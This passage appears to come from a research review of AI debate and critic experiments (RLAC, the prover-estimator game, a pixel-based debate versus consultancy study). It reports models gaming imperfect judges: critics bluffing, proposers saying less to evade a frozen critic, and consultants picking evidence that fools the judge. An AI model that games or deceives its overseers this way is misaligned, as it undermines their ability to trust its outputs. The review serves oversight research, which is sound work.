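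A counterexample could persuade the judge even when it was partly wrong. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star and moves to random neighbours until it has visited every point. For a star with two outer points, the program under review gave an average of six moves. The most effective critique gave the correct figure as four, and the judge's approval of the program fell to zero. The correct figure is five, because the walker takes one move to reach the first outer point and an average of four more to reach the other. The program does fail on this input, but the critique's figure was also wrong. Another critique calculated six for the same input and accepted the program's answer there, but still claimed that the formula must fail for other stars. After reading that critique, the judge approved the program 59% of the time.

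These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's, where preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one. This may be because Arcadia Alignment's judge didn't reason before voting, though the group also tried a judge that did, on the programming problems, and reached the same conclusion about critics.

A better explanation is that selection can't teach the proposer anything new. It chooses from solutions the proposer would have written anyway, so the proposer never learns what a particular critic tends to miss over many problems.

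Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, observed a proposer doing that. Their critic names one likely error in each answer, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program would fail, and an outside validator checks it. The critic earns a reward only if the error is real. Over three rounds of training on programs, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. For a critic that trained alongside the proposer, the share stayed above 39%. On a standard programming test, the proposer's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one.

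With biographies, the proposer learned to say less when the critic was frozen. It gave an average of 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, whereas the proposer with a trained critic gave 21.6. The frozen critic appeared to work slightly better when measured by accuracy, with 82.5% of the proposer's claims correct, compared with 81.7% with a trained critic.

The validator prevents a critic from gaining by bluffing. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. Training a critic therefore seems most useful when something reliable checks its claims. If the only check is a fallible judge, the same training makes the critic better at both finding errors and bluffing, which may be why DeepMind needed a word limit.

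### Training the prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou tried to train small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play the game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to defeat hidden flaws. In this game, an estimator puts a probability on each of the prover's subclaims. The debates were on questions about long stories, and larger models labelled the last subclaim of each debate as true or false. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every round to bring its probabilities closer to those labels, and trained the prover after every fifth round.

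Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost identically to the original model. In a sample debate, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game that rewards honest play in theory won't necessarily produce it in training, and they deny that the small size of the models explains the failure. The second point is hard to establish from this experiment, because the prover never moved away from its starting point and so can't show what a well-trained prover would do. If the subclaims are incoherent, their truth is also little evidence about the original claim, so the estimator has nothing useful to learn. The debates were too short to contain the hidden flaws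 that the game is meant to handle, and the researchers didn't measure such flaws.

The result is relevant to the safety case for debate, which requires evidence that training produces good players. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the players compete.

### Pixels again

In 2026, researchers returned to the 2018 pixel experiment to compare debate with consultancy, which the original had not done. The judge sees four of the 36 squares in an image. In consultancy, one player names what the image shows and picks all four squares. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four to make the judge doubt that answer. A program calculates the players' best moves, so the experiment shows the outcome of perfect play without the complications of training the players.

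The outcome depended on whether the judge could adapt. One judge was trained only on randomly chosen squares and then not updated. As the consultant got better at choosing squares, its accuracy in naming the true class fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images, because it had found rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. In debate, the opponent's choices disrupted these combinations, and accuracy stayed roughly level.

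This resembles DeepMind's result, but debate added little beyond that protection. Averaging the frozen judge's outputs over random sets of squares, with no skilled player, gave accuracy within three points of debate's best on every set of images.

The researchers then trained the judge on the kind of evidence it would see in each format and told it the player's answer. With these changes, debate had almost no advantage. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. On a harder set, debate led by less than one point. In this task, the opponent had helped mainly by compensating for a judge that didn't expect strategically chosen evidence.

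DeepMind's judge was also frozen, so retraining it during the experiment might have provided some of the same protection. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than retraining as models improve, because the critic improves along with the proposer, but they didn't compare the two. Debaters in the pixel task also can't make arguments. An opponent that can point to the faulty line in a long proof may help a judge more than one that can only reveal squares.
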